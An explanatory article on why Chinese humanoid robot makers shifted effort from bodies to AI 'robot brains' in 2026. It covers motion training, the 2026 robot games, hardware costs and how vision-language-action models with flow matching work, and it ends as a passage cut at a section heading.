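# Why Chinese humanoid robot firms turned from hardware to robot brains in 2026

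## What a robot brain is, and what changed in 2026

A robot brain is the learned software that interprets a scene and an instruction and determines what the robot does next. It is the core of embodied AI, which is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a robot or other machine. Chinese humanoid robot makers became known for their hardware, and by 2026 their robots could sprint, dance and do backflips. But the robots still needed new training for each new job, and during that year the industry shifted much of its money and effort to robot brains.

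Gao Yang, co-founder and chief scientist of the Chinese company Spirit AI, told Reuters in Beijing on 17 September 2026 that "the brain is indeed the weakest link in the complete robotics stack" (*Spirit AI founder sees robot brain breakthrough by 2027*, published the next day). The stack is every layer of hardware and software from the motors upwards. Gao has an interest in this diagnosis because his company stakes its future on robot brains, but by the end of the year some firms that built their reputation on robot bodies were saying much the same.

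Spirit AI was founded in February 2024, according to EtherCAT's *Spirit AI (Beijing) Technology*, though the idea dates from 2023. It started in Hangzhou and unveiled its Moz1 robot in June 2025 (eHangzhou, *Chinese AI startup tops global embodied intelligence benchmark*, 2026). The Moz1 is a humanoid on wheels with 26 degrees of freedom, or independent joint movements (Gasgoo, *Spirit AI secures nearly 2 billion yuan in back-to-back funding rounds*). Its successor, the Moz2, appeared in July 2026 and is meant for supermarkets, hotels and offices (Gasgoo, *WAIC 2026*, 2026). The company has about 300 staff, up from nearly 60 at the time of co-founder Han Fengtao's interview in KrASIA's *This startup thinks large models will finally make robots useful*. It has raised more than 670 million dollars, at a valuation of 20 billion yuan (about 2.9 billion dollars).

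Wheels suit Spirit AI's priorities. Han told KrASIA that robots will do most of their useful work with the upper body, and that walking affects performance but isn't central to the task. He said roughly 80 per cent of the effort goes into the model and 20 per cent into hardware. The company still builds its own robots because Han expects the best training data to come from machines that customers already use. He also thinks a company without its own model cannot tell what good hardware looks like.

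### Body, motion controller and brain

The robot brain is the top of a humanoid's three layers, above the body and the motion controller. The body is the hardware: motors, gears, hands, battery, cameras and force sensors. The motion controller is the fast low-level software that keeps the robot balanced and moves its joints. Chinese firms call it the "cerebellum", after the part of the human brain that coordinates movement.

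When somebody in a kitchen tells a robot to put the cup in the sink, the robot's brain receives the words, images of the counter from cameras on the body, and the current position of each joint. It has to determine which object is the cup, where the sink is, what is in the way, and whether to grip the handle or the rim. In many current brains, a single neural network turns the images and words into a short run of movements, perhaps the next second of positions for the arm and fingers, without ever writing out a plan.

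The motion controller receives those positions and calculates how hard each motor should push, typically hundreds of times a second. When the arm reaches forward with the cup, the robot's weight shifts, and a legged robot would fall if its hips and ankles did not compensate. The controller makes these corrections without any information about cups or sinks. A wheeled robot like the Moz1 balances more easily, but its joints still have to move together.

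Then the motors turn and the fingers close. Sensors and cameras send new joint positions, contact forces and images to the brain, and the cycle starts again. If the cup has slipped, the new images show an empty hand. A robot with a good brain tries the grasp again, while one with a poor brain moves its empty hand to the sink.

Some responses can bypass the brain. Spirit AI's robots, for example, brake automatically when they meet excessive force, Gao said in the longer version of the interview, AsiaOne's *Chinese 'robot brain' startup sees ChatGPT-style breakthrough as soon as next year* (2026). A robot can stop its arm this way without understanding what it has hit.

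A rehearsed backflip needs almost nothing from the top layer. Engineers choose the motion in advance and train the motion controller to reproduce it. The robot doesn't have to recognise objects or interpret any words beyond the signal to start. The differences between one performance and the next are mostly in the robot's own state, such as the tilt of its torso at take-off or its landing speed. A backflip is still a hard problem in balance and motor power, but the range of situations is narrow enough for engineers to prepare for it beforehand.

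Nobody can prepare a robot in advance for every situation in a cluttered kitchen. There may be three cups on the counter, one of them full of coffee, and a frying pan already in the sink. Cameras register clear glass poorly. Someone may reach across while the robot is moving. Each of these changes which movement is right, and the motion controller cannot detect that. Handling small objects is also difficult. Even Gao, who expects a breakthrough around mid-2027, listed unscrewing a bottle cap and doing unfamiliar tasks among the things his robots do not yet do well.

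### How a brain learns

The part of the brain that produces movement is called a policy. It is a function, usually a neural network, that maps an observation *o* (images and joint positions) and an instruction *l* to the robot's next actions *a*. This is written *a* = π(*o*, *l*), where π is the policy. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network until it outputs useful actions.

In learning from demonstrations, people perform the task while equipment records it, and training pushes the policy's output at each recorded moment towards what the person did. Many of these recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. Teleoperation provides the data this training needs, camera images paired with the joint movements that a competent operator chose in response. A known weakness of the method is that operators mostly record successes, so a robot that drifts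 slightly off course can soon reach a position that none of the recordings contain, and the policy has little to indicate how to recover.

In reinforcement learning, a robot or a simulated copy of it makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring movements more likely. This suits a backflip, because a computer can easily score whether the robot landed upright and how closely it followed the intended motion, and a simulated robot can fall thousands of times without damage. The cup task is harder to score, because something has to check that the cup is in the sink and in one piece. Attempts on a real robot are also slow. Firms therefore often use reinforcement learning late, to refine a policy that has already learned from demonstrations. Han described that order to KrASIA and compared the earlier stages to learning to swim, with internet videos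 giving the model the general idea and teleoperated examples then acting as its coach.

A robot brain usually starts as a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Further training, called post-training, fits the model to a particular robot or task. The amount of post-training each new job requires is a fair practical measure of how general the brain is. If a factory needs new demonstrations every time it changes a product, the robot has only a limited advantage over conventional automation.

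Researchers call the missing quality generalisation, which means succeeding with objects, rooms or tasks that were not in the training data. Robots can generalise to different degrees. A robot trained on white mugs might handle a blue one, but fail in a kitchen with a different sink and be unable to use a dishwasher at all. A demonstration video rarely shows how well a robot generalises, because viewers do not know what was in the training data.

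Performance is usually measured by the success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task as the test defines it. Spirit AI's robots reach 90 per cent on simple tasks in structured living rooms, which are arranged to limit surprises, according to *Spirit AI founder sees robot brain breakthrough by 2027*. The success rate is lower for a series of tasks. If tidying a room takes five such tasks and each succeeds independently nine times in ten, the robot completes all five 59 per cent of the time. Results for similar technology can also differ widely between tests. Spirit AI's earlier model, Spirit v1.5, led a public test of 30 everyday tasks on real robots in January 2026, and eHangzhou reported that it was the only model there with a success rate above 50 per cent.

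### The turn to brains, 2023 to 2026

The complaint that robots lacked intelligence came well before the humanoid boom. On 30 June 2023 Han Fengtao, then chief technology officer of the industrial robot maker Rokae Robotics, published a 10,000-word essay asking why robots were still absent from everyday life and sales were still sluggish after years of hype. According to KrASIA, he argued that robots were hard to use because they were not intelligent, and that large models could fix this. Months later he left Rokae, which he has since described as a hammer looking for nails, and started Spirit AI with Gao, a Berkeley-trained researcher who teaches at Tsinghua University.

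KrASIA dates the change in investors' attitudes to October 2024, when the American start-up Physical Intelligence showed a robot folding clothes, a long task with soft material that earlier systems had failed to do. Spirit AI released a similar video the following March. Investors were still divided when Han gave his interview, and he expected the doubters to change their minds by the end of that year.

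The Chinese public, meanwhile, was paying attention to the robots' bodies. In January 2025, humanoids from Unitree, a Hangzhou robot maker, became famous overnight after dancing in the Spring Festival Gala, the state broadcaster's new year variety show. When his interviewer raised Unitree's popularity, Han predicted that once the buzz died down people would start asking, "What can this robot actually do?"

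By August 2026 exhibitors at the World Robot Conference, an annual trade show in Beijing, were trying to answer him. People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots move from demonstrations to real-world applications* (2026) reports that they had concentrated on running and jumping in earlier years but in 2026 emphasised practical work such as inspecting facilities, sorting goods, folding laundry and cooking. The robot maker UBTech had about ten humanoids lifting, stacking and sorting in one coordinated logistics line, according to Xinhua's *Robot conference spotlights commercial push for China's robot sector* (2026). Another booth covered a wall with more than 30 live feeds of robots in different Chinese cities, including one in traffic-police uniform at a junction and one in a car dealership. People's Daily Online's *From the stage to the shop floor* (2026) notes that none of them was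 dancing. The show had 36 per cent more exhibitors than in 2025.

Exhibitors still performed stunts. Photographs in Xinhua's *Robots show off skills at 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing* (2026) include rope jumping and football alongside laundry and breakfast-making, and EngineAI, a Shenzhen company, put on robot combat. A trade show is weak evidence of competence, because exhibitors arrange their own scenes and a live feed does not reveal whether a person is steering the robot. It is better evidence of what exhibitors think customers want. The Humanoid Robot Games opened in Beijing the day before the conference closed. Xinhua's *Robot events in China highlight accelerating embodied intelligence innovation through industrial application* (2026) reports that humanoids beat the human records for 100 and 400 metres there, but that entrepreneurs at the Games said purely demonstrative products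 were unlikely to win orders.

Robot makers' statements show the shift toward brains more clearly than the exhibits do. EngineAI's founder, Zhao Tongyang, ranks the AI brain above the natural gait that his company worked hard to achieve, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *Giving humanoid robots an "AI brain" is key to future innovation* (2026). In July, industry insiders at a Shanghai AI conference said that Chinese robotics companies lacked both a good brain and enough data, as Chen reported in *China's robot firms' lament* (2026).

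AgiBot, a large humanoid maker in Shanghai, is one example of the change. It kept improving its robots in 2026, but it also released a new foundation model in April and expanded its simulation software and data collection. Wu (2026) argued in *Robot companies are becoming AI companies* that firms used to compete on mechanical design, joints, motion control and supply chains, and that the open questions now are whether a robot can handle a task nobody programmed and pass on what it has learned to other robots. Wu did not conclude that hardware had become less important.

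By November, news reports were describing the shift as industry-wide. On November 2, *China's robot makers have mastered the moves* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Business Times, described companies pouring resources into AI. It drew on interviews with analysts and with founders and executives at five Chinese robotics firms. Dermot McGrath, who runs a technology consultancy in Shanghai, told Reuters that as hardware prices fell, robot makers had concluded "the margin won't come from the hardware but from the brain". On November 30, Xinhua's Korean-language report *中 체화지능, '몸체' 경쟁에서 '두뇌' 경쟁으로 전환 가속* (2026) described a move from competition over bodies to competition over brains. In it, AgiBot's co-founder Yao Maoqing said that a robot company without its own large model has no future. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said that mastering brain technology would be a priority on which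 his company's development depends. Wang's remark carries particular weight because Unitree is famous for how its robots move.

Some firms have worked on robot brains since they were founded. EqualOcean (2026), a Chinese research firm, says AgiBot set out to develop "brain plus body" when it started in February 2023. Galaxea, founded in September 2023, describes itself in EtherCAT's *Xinghaitu (Beijing) Artificial Intelligence Technology (GalaXea)* as a developer of both foundation models and robots. X Square Robot followed that December, and in AAP's *X Square Robot Secures $140 Million in Series A++ Funding* its founder, Wang Qian, calls the robot brain the key to real-world tasks. These are largely the companies' own descriptions, and a firm raising money in an AI boom has reason to stress its AI. Still, the founding dates and Han's essay date serious work on brains to at least three years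 before the headlines. In 2026 the balance of effort and money changed, as specialists in brains attracted far more investment and companies known for bodies made the brain a priority.

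## Why running and backflips no longer set firms apart

By 2026 a company with a decent humanoid body could use published methods and widely available simulators to teach it to run, dance or flip. The bodies were also getting cheaper and more alike. The fastest robots still came from very few makers, but a lead in movement had become hard to keep.

### How a humanoid learns a backflip

Training usually starts with a recording of a person. Researchers can film a performer with motion-capture equipment, or reconstruct the movement from ordinary video, as *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) did to teach a humanoid to fall. They can also download a recorded motion, as *OmniRetarget* (2025) did with a parkour backflip from an online animation library.

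A robot can't copy the recording directly, because its limbs have different proportions and its joints different limits. Engineers first fit the movement to the robot, a step called retargeting. For each frame, software searches for joint angles that put the robot's feet, hands and torso in roughly the right places. A careless fit can leave a foot sliding along the floor when it should be carrying weight. *Fast Motion Retargeting Pipeline for Scalable Humanoid Robot Learning* (2026) removed the sliding with an extra calculation that enforces the physics of contact. Policies trained on the corrected motions had a median position error of 86 millimetres instead of 106, although a second measure of position barely changed.

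The policy then trains in simulation. At each step it receives the robot's joint angles and speeds, the tilt of the torso and the next part of the reference motion, and it outputs a target angle for every joint. A simple rule, acting like a spring and damper, converts the difference between the target and actual angles into motor force. The simulator calculates the robot's next movement, and the cycle repeats dozens of times a second.

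At first the network's numbers are random and the robot collapses immediately. The training program typically runs thousands of copies of the robot in parallel, each trying slightly different movements, and reinforces the movements that score well. In an hour, four thousand copies practising at normal speed accumulate more than five months of experience.

A simplified reward for one step of practice looks like this:

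*r* = *w*₁ · exp(−*e*² / σ²) + *w*₂ · *u* − *w*₃ · *c*

Here *e* is the distance between the robot's pose and the reference pose at that moment, and σ sets how strict the scoring is. The exponential is 1 for a perfect match, 0.37 when *e* equals σ, and 0.02 when *e* is twice σ. The value *u* is 1 until the robot falls and 0 afterwards. The penalty *c* grows with jerky movements, badly placed feet or excessive force, and engineers choose the weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ to balance the three terms. Training maximises the total of *r* over the whole attempt, so a robot that falls in the first second loses all the reward it could have received later. A robot doing a backflip is upside down halfway through, so "fallen" has to mean that its torso has strayed too far from the reference rather than from the vertical.

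Real rewards have more terms but a similar structure. *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) scores how closely the robot's joint angles, joint speeds, body positions and body rotations match the reference motion, and adds four penalties for unsafe stepping.

For difficult movements, a robot also needs to practise from the middle of the motion. *From Language to Locomotion* (2025) reports that policies often fail if every attempt begins at the start. A robot that can't yet take off never gets to practise landing. So the program starts some copies of the robot partway through the motion, even in mid-air, and the policy learns the take-off, rotation and landing in parallel.

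A policy trained in simulation on only one perfect floor may slip on a real one. Engineers therefore vary the simulation between attempts, which they call domain randomisation. *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* varies friction, mass, motor strength and control delay, and gives the simulated robot random shoves. The properties of the real robot and floor then only have to be within the range used in training. How much variation is best remains unsettled. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) found that randomisation made the real robot steadier. BeyondMimic, the earlier method whose setup that paper mostly followed, kept randomisation to a minimum.

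Finally, engineers copy the trained network onto the robot. Many first test it in a second simulator, where a network that has only learned the quirks of the first is likely to fail. *RoboDreamer* (2026) describes this sequence, from Nvidia's IsaacLab to the MuJoCo simulator to a real Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall. *Retargeting Matters* (2025) tested each network 4,096 times under randomised conditions and another 100 times in a setup that reproduced the timing errors and sensor noise of the real robot's software.

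The method works so well partly because running and flipping are relatively easy to simulate. A robot's limbs are stiff and usually touch only the floor, so the simulator's errors are small enough for domain randomisation to cover. Handling objects is much harder to simulate. Practice requires little more than computer time, and the simulator already has every number needed to calculate the reward. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* describes an algorithm that trains basic locomotion in that time and also taught a real G1 a dance lasting more than two minutes. With *OmniRetarget*, a G1 climbed a platform 70 per cent of its own height.

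*Retargeting Matters* trained a separate policy for each motion, though other policies can each follow many. The method is public, which matters more for competition between firms. Five of these papers report results on a real G1, which Unitree sells to anyone. A firm whose main attraction is a backflip therefore now competes with its customers' research projects.

### The 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games

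The second World Humanoid Robot Games ran from 22 to 26 August 2026 at Beijing's National Speed Skating Oval. It drew 2,056 robots from 666 teams, up from 280 teams the year before, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese robot beats Usain Bolt's 100m world record at Beijing games* (2026). The table compares the best results, as Xinhua reported them after the finals, with the human records that Beijing News listed.

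| Event | Human record | Winning robot, 2025 | Best robot, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 9.58 s | 21.50 s | 8.64 s |
| 400 m | 43.03 s | 1 min 28.03 s | 38.15 s |
| 1,500 m | 3 min 26.00 s | 6 min 34.40 s | 2 min 21.64 s |
| High jump | 2.45 m (with run-up) | 0.96 m (standing) | 3.40 m (standing) |

Tiangong robots from the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics set all four 2026 marks, and one model, the Tiangong Ultra, ran all three running times. The high jump beats humans by more than the table suggests, because the human record without a run-up is only about 1.6 metres, according to Wang (2026), in *视频｜远超人类，机器人跳高跳出2.8843米*. In the long jump, the best robot reached 7.97 metres, up from 1.25 metres in 2025 but short of the human record of 8.95. The smaller robots raced in their own class, where the winning times of 11.98 seconds for 100 metres and 45.66 for 400 metres were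 also slower than the human records.

These are not official athletics records. Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* points out that the robots competed in their own categories and under their own conditions. Their designers can also rebuild them between races. Honor, a smartphone maker, lengthened the legs of its Lightning robot by 10 centimetres before the Games. Han Gang, a motion-control specialist at the Beijing centre, told Beijing News that the Tiangong Ultra's joints produce enough torque for a small electric car. Officials did check each runner's height and required rubber soles without spikes.

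The robots did not have to stop gracefully. In the 100-metre final, several runners, including the champion, hit the padded barrier beyond the finish. Sparks flew, staff arrived with fire extinguishers, and almost all the runners eventually left on stretchers, according to ABC News' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026). An engineer with one of the Tiangong teams told Xinhua that they had accepted a compromise to maximise the robot's speed.

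The robots ran with much less human help than in 2025, when operators with remote controls ran behind them. Organisers made the 100 metres fully autonomous (Beijing Daily, April 2026) and later did the same for the 400 metres, the 1,500 metres and the relay (Xinhua, June 2026). An operator still sent the robot a command to go after hearing the starting gun. The robot then ran on its own until the finish, where officials told operators over an intercom to stop it remotely, according to Beijing News. Only the obstacle races still allowed remote control during the race.

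Running a race autonomously takes little understanding. In 2025 most of the self-guided robots used a camera to follow the white lane lines, and many drifted off course. In 2026 the teams scanned the arena beforehand to build a three-dimensional map. During the race, a laser scanner on the robot's head located the robot on that map to within centimetres, and the robot followed a planned path around the track. This works well for a race, but it depends on a fixed hall, an empty lane and an unchanging route.

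A robot could learn the gait itself in simulation. The Tiangong Omni, which is less than 1.4 metres tall and won the small-class 400 metres, ran bent forward with its hands held up near its face. Han told CCTV News that the robot had arrived at this posture through its own learning. Swinging the arms fast loads the shoulder motors and heats them, and the posture avoids that. The training only had to find what made this particular body fast, without taking the idea from a human sprinter.

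The robots performed worse when the course was less predictable. CCTV Finance reported that in the obstacle races some robots climbed a one-metre platform and then fell flat on the other side, and that one tripped on a hurdle and was taken off on a stretcher. One robot fell at the platform in the afternoon and got through in the evening after its student operator, not the robot itself, switched it to a sideways crawl. In table tennis, two robots served and returned the ball without remote control, but the winning team's robot had no vision of its own and followed the ball through ten cameras around the court.

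Robots in the 400-metre relay did not pass a baton; two robots' bodies only had to overlap within a 30-metre zone at each handover. Even so, the winning Tiangong team took 2 minutes 20.79 seconds, and few teams finished, according to Beijing Youth Daily. A single Tiangong Ultra had covered the same distance in 38.15 seconds.

The results are mixed on whether speed still separates firms. Tiangong won the major large-class running finals, and its only close rival was Honor's Lightning. However, the two robots finished 0.08 seconds apart in their opening heat, and their best times in separate races three days later differed by the same margin, 8.86 seconds against 8.94, according to Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026). Three different teams entered Lightnings in the 400-metre final, and all of these robots beat the human record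 and finished within two seconds of the winner, according to Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026). Lightning won the half-marathon in April in 50 minutes 26 seconds, nearly seven minutes faster than the human record.

Unitree's H1 won both the 400 and the 1,500 metres in 2025. A year later, another maker's robot won both races in less than half the time.

### Cheaper bodies and shared parts

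Better motors, batteries and cooling explain much of that improvement, and robot makers can increasingly buy them. Yicai Global's *Falling Costs, Converging Hardware Push Humanoid Robot Race Toward AI*, based on interviews at the Games, reports that competing robots' components are becoming more similar while their brains remain very different.

Tan Peng, board secretary of Zhuoyu Technology, which supplies motors and joint modules, told Yicai Global that customers used to ask for heavily customised parts, want a new version every three to six months, and then buy enough for a few dozen robots. In 2026, he said, they picked a proven design, and a first order could equip 1,000 robots. Orders of that size allow a supplier to invest in tooling and testing, and when it improves a joint, every maker that buys it benefits.

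The cost of a humanoid that can run has fallen from several million yuan a few years ago to around 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), according to EngineAI's founder, Zhao Tongyang. Zhao sells humanoids and his figure is rounded, but retail prices make it believable. *With Meager Spending in R&D, Unitree Robotics Deserves 4.2 Billion Yuan* (Sun, 2026) reports that Unitree's prospectus lists the basic G1 from 85,000 yuan (about $12,300) and the smaller R1 Air from 29,900 yuan (about $4,300). Neither model is comparable to the Tiangong Ultra, and dexterous hands or more computing power cost extra.

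The barrier to building a humanoid that moves well enough to sell has gone, but hardware is not entirely a commodity. The Beijing centre and Unitree both design their own high-power joints, and the robot that set the records had exceptional ones.

Makers shipped more than 22,000 humanoids worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to figures from the market research firm Counterpoint in Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling* (2026). Five Chinese companies accounted for 86 per cent of them, as Lucia (2026) notes in *China's Humanoid Robot Boom, Part III*. She credits the country's manufacturing base, especially the electric-car industry, whose suppliers already made batteries, sensors and other parts that humanoids need. Because Chinese makers can all use the same suppliers, this advantage over foreign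 firms does much less to set them apart from each other.

Robots that dance well have a market, but most current demand comes from entertainment and research. In the same Counterpoint figures, entertainment and performance accounted for 33.6 per cent of shipments, and research and data production for another 27 per cent. Manufacturing accounted for 12.8 per cent, and warehousing and logistics for 4.9 per cent.

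### Unitree's motion-first strategy

Unitree is the clearest example of a company that grew by perfecting movement first, an approach Sun calls "cerebellum-first". While robot brains everywhere were still experimental, Unitree spent most of its limited early research money on motion control and the hardware it needs.

Unitree did this cheaply, spending about 90 million yuan (roughly 13 million dollars) on research and development in 2024. It says it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids the following year. The company designs and makes its own joint modules, which combine a motor, gears and position sensors, so it can change a design without waiting for a supplier. Its humanoids also share joints, battery systems and software with the four-legged robots it has built since 2017, which spreads the cost of each improvement over more machines. Backflips were also good advertising, and two consecutive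 appearances at the Spring Festival Gala made Unitree's name nearly synonymous with robots for many Chinese consumers.

This probably wasn't a mistake, since customers could see and buy good movement years before anyone could sell them a good brain, and laboratories wanted a sturdy, affordable body for testing their own software. Unitree encouraged the laboratories by publishing its reinforcement learning platform. That brought in outside improvements and made the G1 a standard research machine, but it also helped spread the skill Unitree was known for.

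Unitree quickly lost its lead in running speed. Its H1 once held a humanoid record of 3.3 metres per second, but the Tiangong Ultra that won in Beijing averaged 11.6.

The strategy also left Unitree with work to do on robot brains. The company acknowledges in its prospectus that it had not yet deployed its own general-purpose foundation model in its robots at scale, and that slow progress on brains would make it uncertain when the robots could be widely used. Sun describes Unitree's robots as platforms that customers have to develop further before the robots can do a job. By then Unitree had released two open-source robot-brain models, and it planned to spend nearly half of the 4.2 billion yuan it sought from its share sale on model research.

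## How a vision-language-action model turns an instruction into movement

Many of the robot brains that Chinese firms released in 2026 are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA takes camera images, an instruction and the robot's joint positions, and outputs movements. It combines two neural networks. The larger one, a vision-language model, has already learned from a vast number of images and texts what a towel looks like and what "fold" means. The smaller one, an action module, produces the movements.

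American companies developed the design first. Google's RT-2 (2023) produced movements much as a chatbot produces words, by choosing from a fixed list, so it had to round every movement to the nearest entry. Physical Intelligence's π0 (2024) added a separate module for movement that can output any value. *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) names π0 and the same team's earlier CogACT as the pattern for its model. The other Chinese models described below have the same two parts.

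### One cycle, from cameras to motors

*Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (Cai, Guo et al., 2026) gives typical sizes and speeds for a VLA that runs on a consumer graphics card. The model, from the phone and car maker Xiaomi, has 4.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and controls a pair of robot arms. Suppose somebody tells the robot to fold a towel.

Two wrist cameras and a third that views the whole table supply images, and sensors report the position of every joint. The vision-language model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen with about 4 billion parameters, cuts each image into small patches. It converts every patch and every piece of the instruction into a list of numbers called a token. Each layer of the network then updates every token using other tokens. After many layers, the token for one image patch reflects that the patch shows the corner of a towel and that the instruction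 is about towels.

The action module combines this result with the joint positions and outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements that the model computes all at once. Xiaomi's chunk contains 30 target positions and covers one second. The model takes 80 milliseconds to compute the chunk, but the robot moves to a new target every 33 milliseconds, so a model that computed one target at a time would fall behind.

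The motion controller then carries out the chunk one target at a time. Before it finishes, the model computes the next chunk from new camera images.

A robot with fingers needs a different list of movements from one with simple grippers. *From Foundation to Application* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ant Group's LingBot-VLA 2.0 handles this by using one list of 55 numbers for 20 types of robot. The arm joints have 14 places in the list, the grippers two, the waist four and so on, and the software pads the places a given robot doesn't need. Most of these robots receive 30 targets a second, though two models from Galaxea receive 15.

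### Flow matching

Models usually produce the chunk with flow matching, which turns random numbers into a movement in a few steps. This avoids a problem with a more obvious method.

Suppose a vase stands between the robot's hand and a cup. To get round it, half of the people who recorded demonstrations turned one joint 20 degrees to the right (+20), and half turned it 20 degrees to the left (−20). The obvious method is to have the network output one angle, *p*, and to penalise its squared distance from the demonstrated angles. The average penalty is then ½(20 − *p*)² + ½(−20 − *p*)² = 400 + *p*², which is smallest when *p* is 0. The network therefore learns to move the hand straight into the vase, which none of the demonstrators did.

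Flow matching trains the network on a different problem. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, describe the version in the first LingBot-VLA. The training program takes a demonstrated chunk, *A*, and a chunk of random noise, ε, and blends them:

*A*ₛ = *s* · *A* + (1 − *s*) · ε

The number *s* sets the proportions. At *s* = 0 the blend is pure noise, and at *s* = 1 it is the demonstrated movement. As *s* rises from 0 to 1, the blend moves in a straight line from ε to *A*, with a constant velocity of *A* − ε. The network has to estimate this velocity from the blend, and the training loss measures its error:

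*L*(θ) = E ‖ *v*(*A*ₛ, *O*, *s*; θ) − (*A* − ε) ‖²

Here θ is the network's parameters and *v* is the velocity it outputs. *O* is the observation, which consists of the camera images, the instruction and the joint positions. The double bars with the exponent mean the sum of the squared errors over every number in the chunk. E is the average over many demonstrations, noise samples and values of *s* between 0 and 1. Training adjusts θ to make *L* as small as possible.

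Suppose a single joint has a demonstrated angle of +20 degrees, a noise value of −10 degrees and *s* = 0.4. The blend is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2 degrees, and the correct velocity is 20 − (−10) = 30. Moving at that velocity for the remaining 0.6 of the interval adds 18 degrees, which brings the joint value from 2 to the demonstrated 20.

At work, the robot has no demonstration to blend. The program draws random noise, asks the network for a velocity, moves the chunk a short way in that direction, and repeats until *s* reaches 1. With a step of size Δ, the rule is:

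*A*ₛ₊Δ = *A*ₛ + Δ · *v*(*A*ₛ, *O*, *s*; θ)

Return to the vase and suppose that training went perfectly. The network still outputs an average, but only over the demonstrations that could have produced the present blend. If the current angle is *x* and the average of the possible endpoints is *m*, the velocity is (*m* − *x*) / (1 − *s*). When the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, the average endpoint is

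*m* = 20 · tanh( *s* · *x* / (20 · (1 − *s*)²) )

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The table follows three steps of one third each from a random start at +10 degrees.

| *s* before the step | Angle *x* | Average endpoint *m* | Velocity | Angle after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0° | 0.0° | −10.0 | 6.7° |
| 1/3 | 6.7° | 4.9° | −2.7 | 5.8° |
| 2/3 | 5.8° | 18.8° | 39.0 | 18.8° |

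At the start the angle is pure noise and gives no clue about which way to go, so the network moves it toward the middle. By the second step, a positive angle is slightly more likely to have come from a demonstration that went right. By the third step it is much more likely, and the joint ends up close to +20 degrees. By the same arithmetic, a start at −10 degrees ends at −18.8. The starting noise therefore determines whether the robot goes left or right.

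With three steps, about one random start in eight in this example still ends within 10 degrees of the middle, because the noise began too close to zero. With five steps the share falls to about one in 75, and with ten it is negligible. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and its successor in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) both use five steps, while CogACT2 uses ten. Each extra step adds another pass through the action module before the robot's next movement is ready.

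A real chunk contains much more than one angle. For two seven-joint arms with grippers, LingBot-VLA's 50 targets contain 800 numbers. The model adjusts them all together, so the chunk can follow one complete route round the vase instead of switching sides halfway.

Xiaomi also solves the same problem in another way early in training. The vision-language model outputs several candidate chunks, and the program corrects only the one closest to the demonstration. One candidate can then specialise in going left and another in going right.

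### LingBot-VLA's data and results

Robbyant, Ant Group's robotics company, released LingBot-VLA in January 2026. The model is useful to examine because its developers published disappointing results as well as good ones. They trained it on about 20,000 hours of recorded teleoperation from nine types of two-armed robot. People cut the recordings into short actions, and a large vision-language model then wrote an instruction for each.

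Its two networks run side by side. At every layer, the action module can use what the vision-language model has computed about the images and the instruction. Information does not flow the other way, so the future movements in the training data cannot affect how the vision-language model processes the scene.

Ordinary camera images do not record distance, so the developers also trained a version whose vision-language model had to reproduce the output of a separate depth-estimation model. This raised the average success rate on real robots from 16.20 to 16.87 per cent, but lowered it on two of the four robots.

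Those averages come from an unusually large test. Wu and colleagues gave robots from AgiBot, AgileX, Galaxea and Leju 100 table-top tasks each. Operators recorded 150 demonstrations of every task on a robot, and the team kept the best 130 for post-training. The model then had 15 attempts at each task, with a three-minute limit. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot completed every step. A second measure, the progress score, gave partial credit, so completing four of six steps scored 0.67.

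LingBot-VLA had the highest success rate of the four models tested, but it failed about five times out of six. Its average progress score was 35.16 per cent, about twice its success rate. After post-training on the same demonstrations, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 succeeded in 13.00 per cent of attempts, Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 in 7.31 per cent and X Square Robot's WALL-OSS in 3.85 per cent. Robbyant nevertheless describes LingBot-VLA's generalisation as "extensive" on its page, *LingBot-VLA*.

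The test conditions were close to those of the demonstrations. The team tested each model on the same individual robots that had produced the demonstrations and recreated the original set-up, changing only the position and orientation of the objects. Results varied widely between tasks. On the AgileX robot, LingBot-VLA completed one task in all 15 attempts, but on another it averaged 66 per cent progress without finishing once. In simulation, where the tasks were different, it succeeded in more than 86 per cent of attempts.

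The team trained versions of the model on 3,000 to 20,000 hours of data and tested them on 25 of the tasks. Success and progress both rose with more data on all three robots in this comparison, and were still rising at 20,000 hours. More hours usually bring more variety, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Which robot the data came from also seems to matter. GR00T did much better on Galaxea's R1 Pro than on the other robots, matching π0.5 there, and Wu and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of R1 Pro data in GR00T's earlier training.

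Broad training also reduced the number of new demonstrations needed for each task. On eight tasks, LingBot-VLA did better with 80 demonstrations per task than π0.5 did with 130. But someone still has to record 80 demonstrations for each new task, and even then the robot may fail most of the time.

Version 2.0, released in July, had three times as much training data, including 10,000 hours of first-person video of people working with their hands. It also learns to predict features of the scene at the end of each chunk. World-action models go further and predict future scenes and actions together. Wu and colleagues trained one policy per robot on nine tasks at once. The success rate on the AgileX robot rose from 30.0 per cent with version 1.0 to 34.4 per cent with version 2.0, while both versions scored 15.6 per cent on the Galaxea R1 Pro. Every task's result is a multiple of ten per cent,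 which suggests ten attempts per task, so the gain on the AgileX robot may be only four more successes in 90 attempts.

### How other designs differ

The models below all pair a vision-language model with an action module. They differ more in their training and in how they run on the robot.

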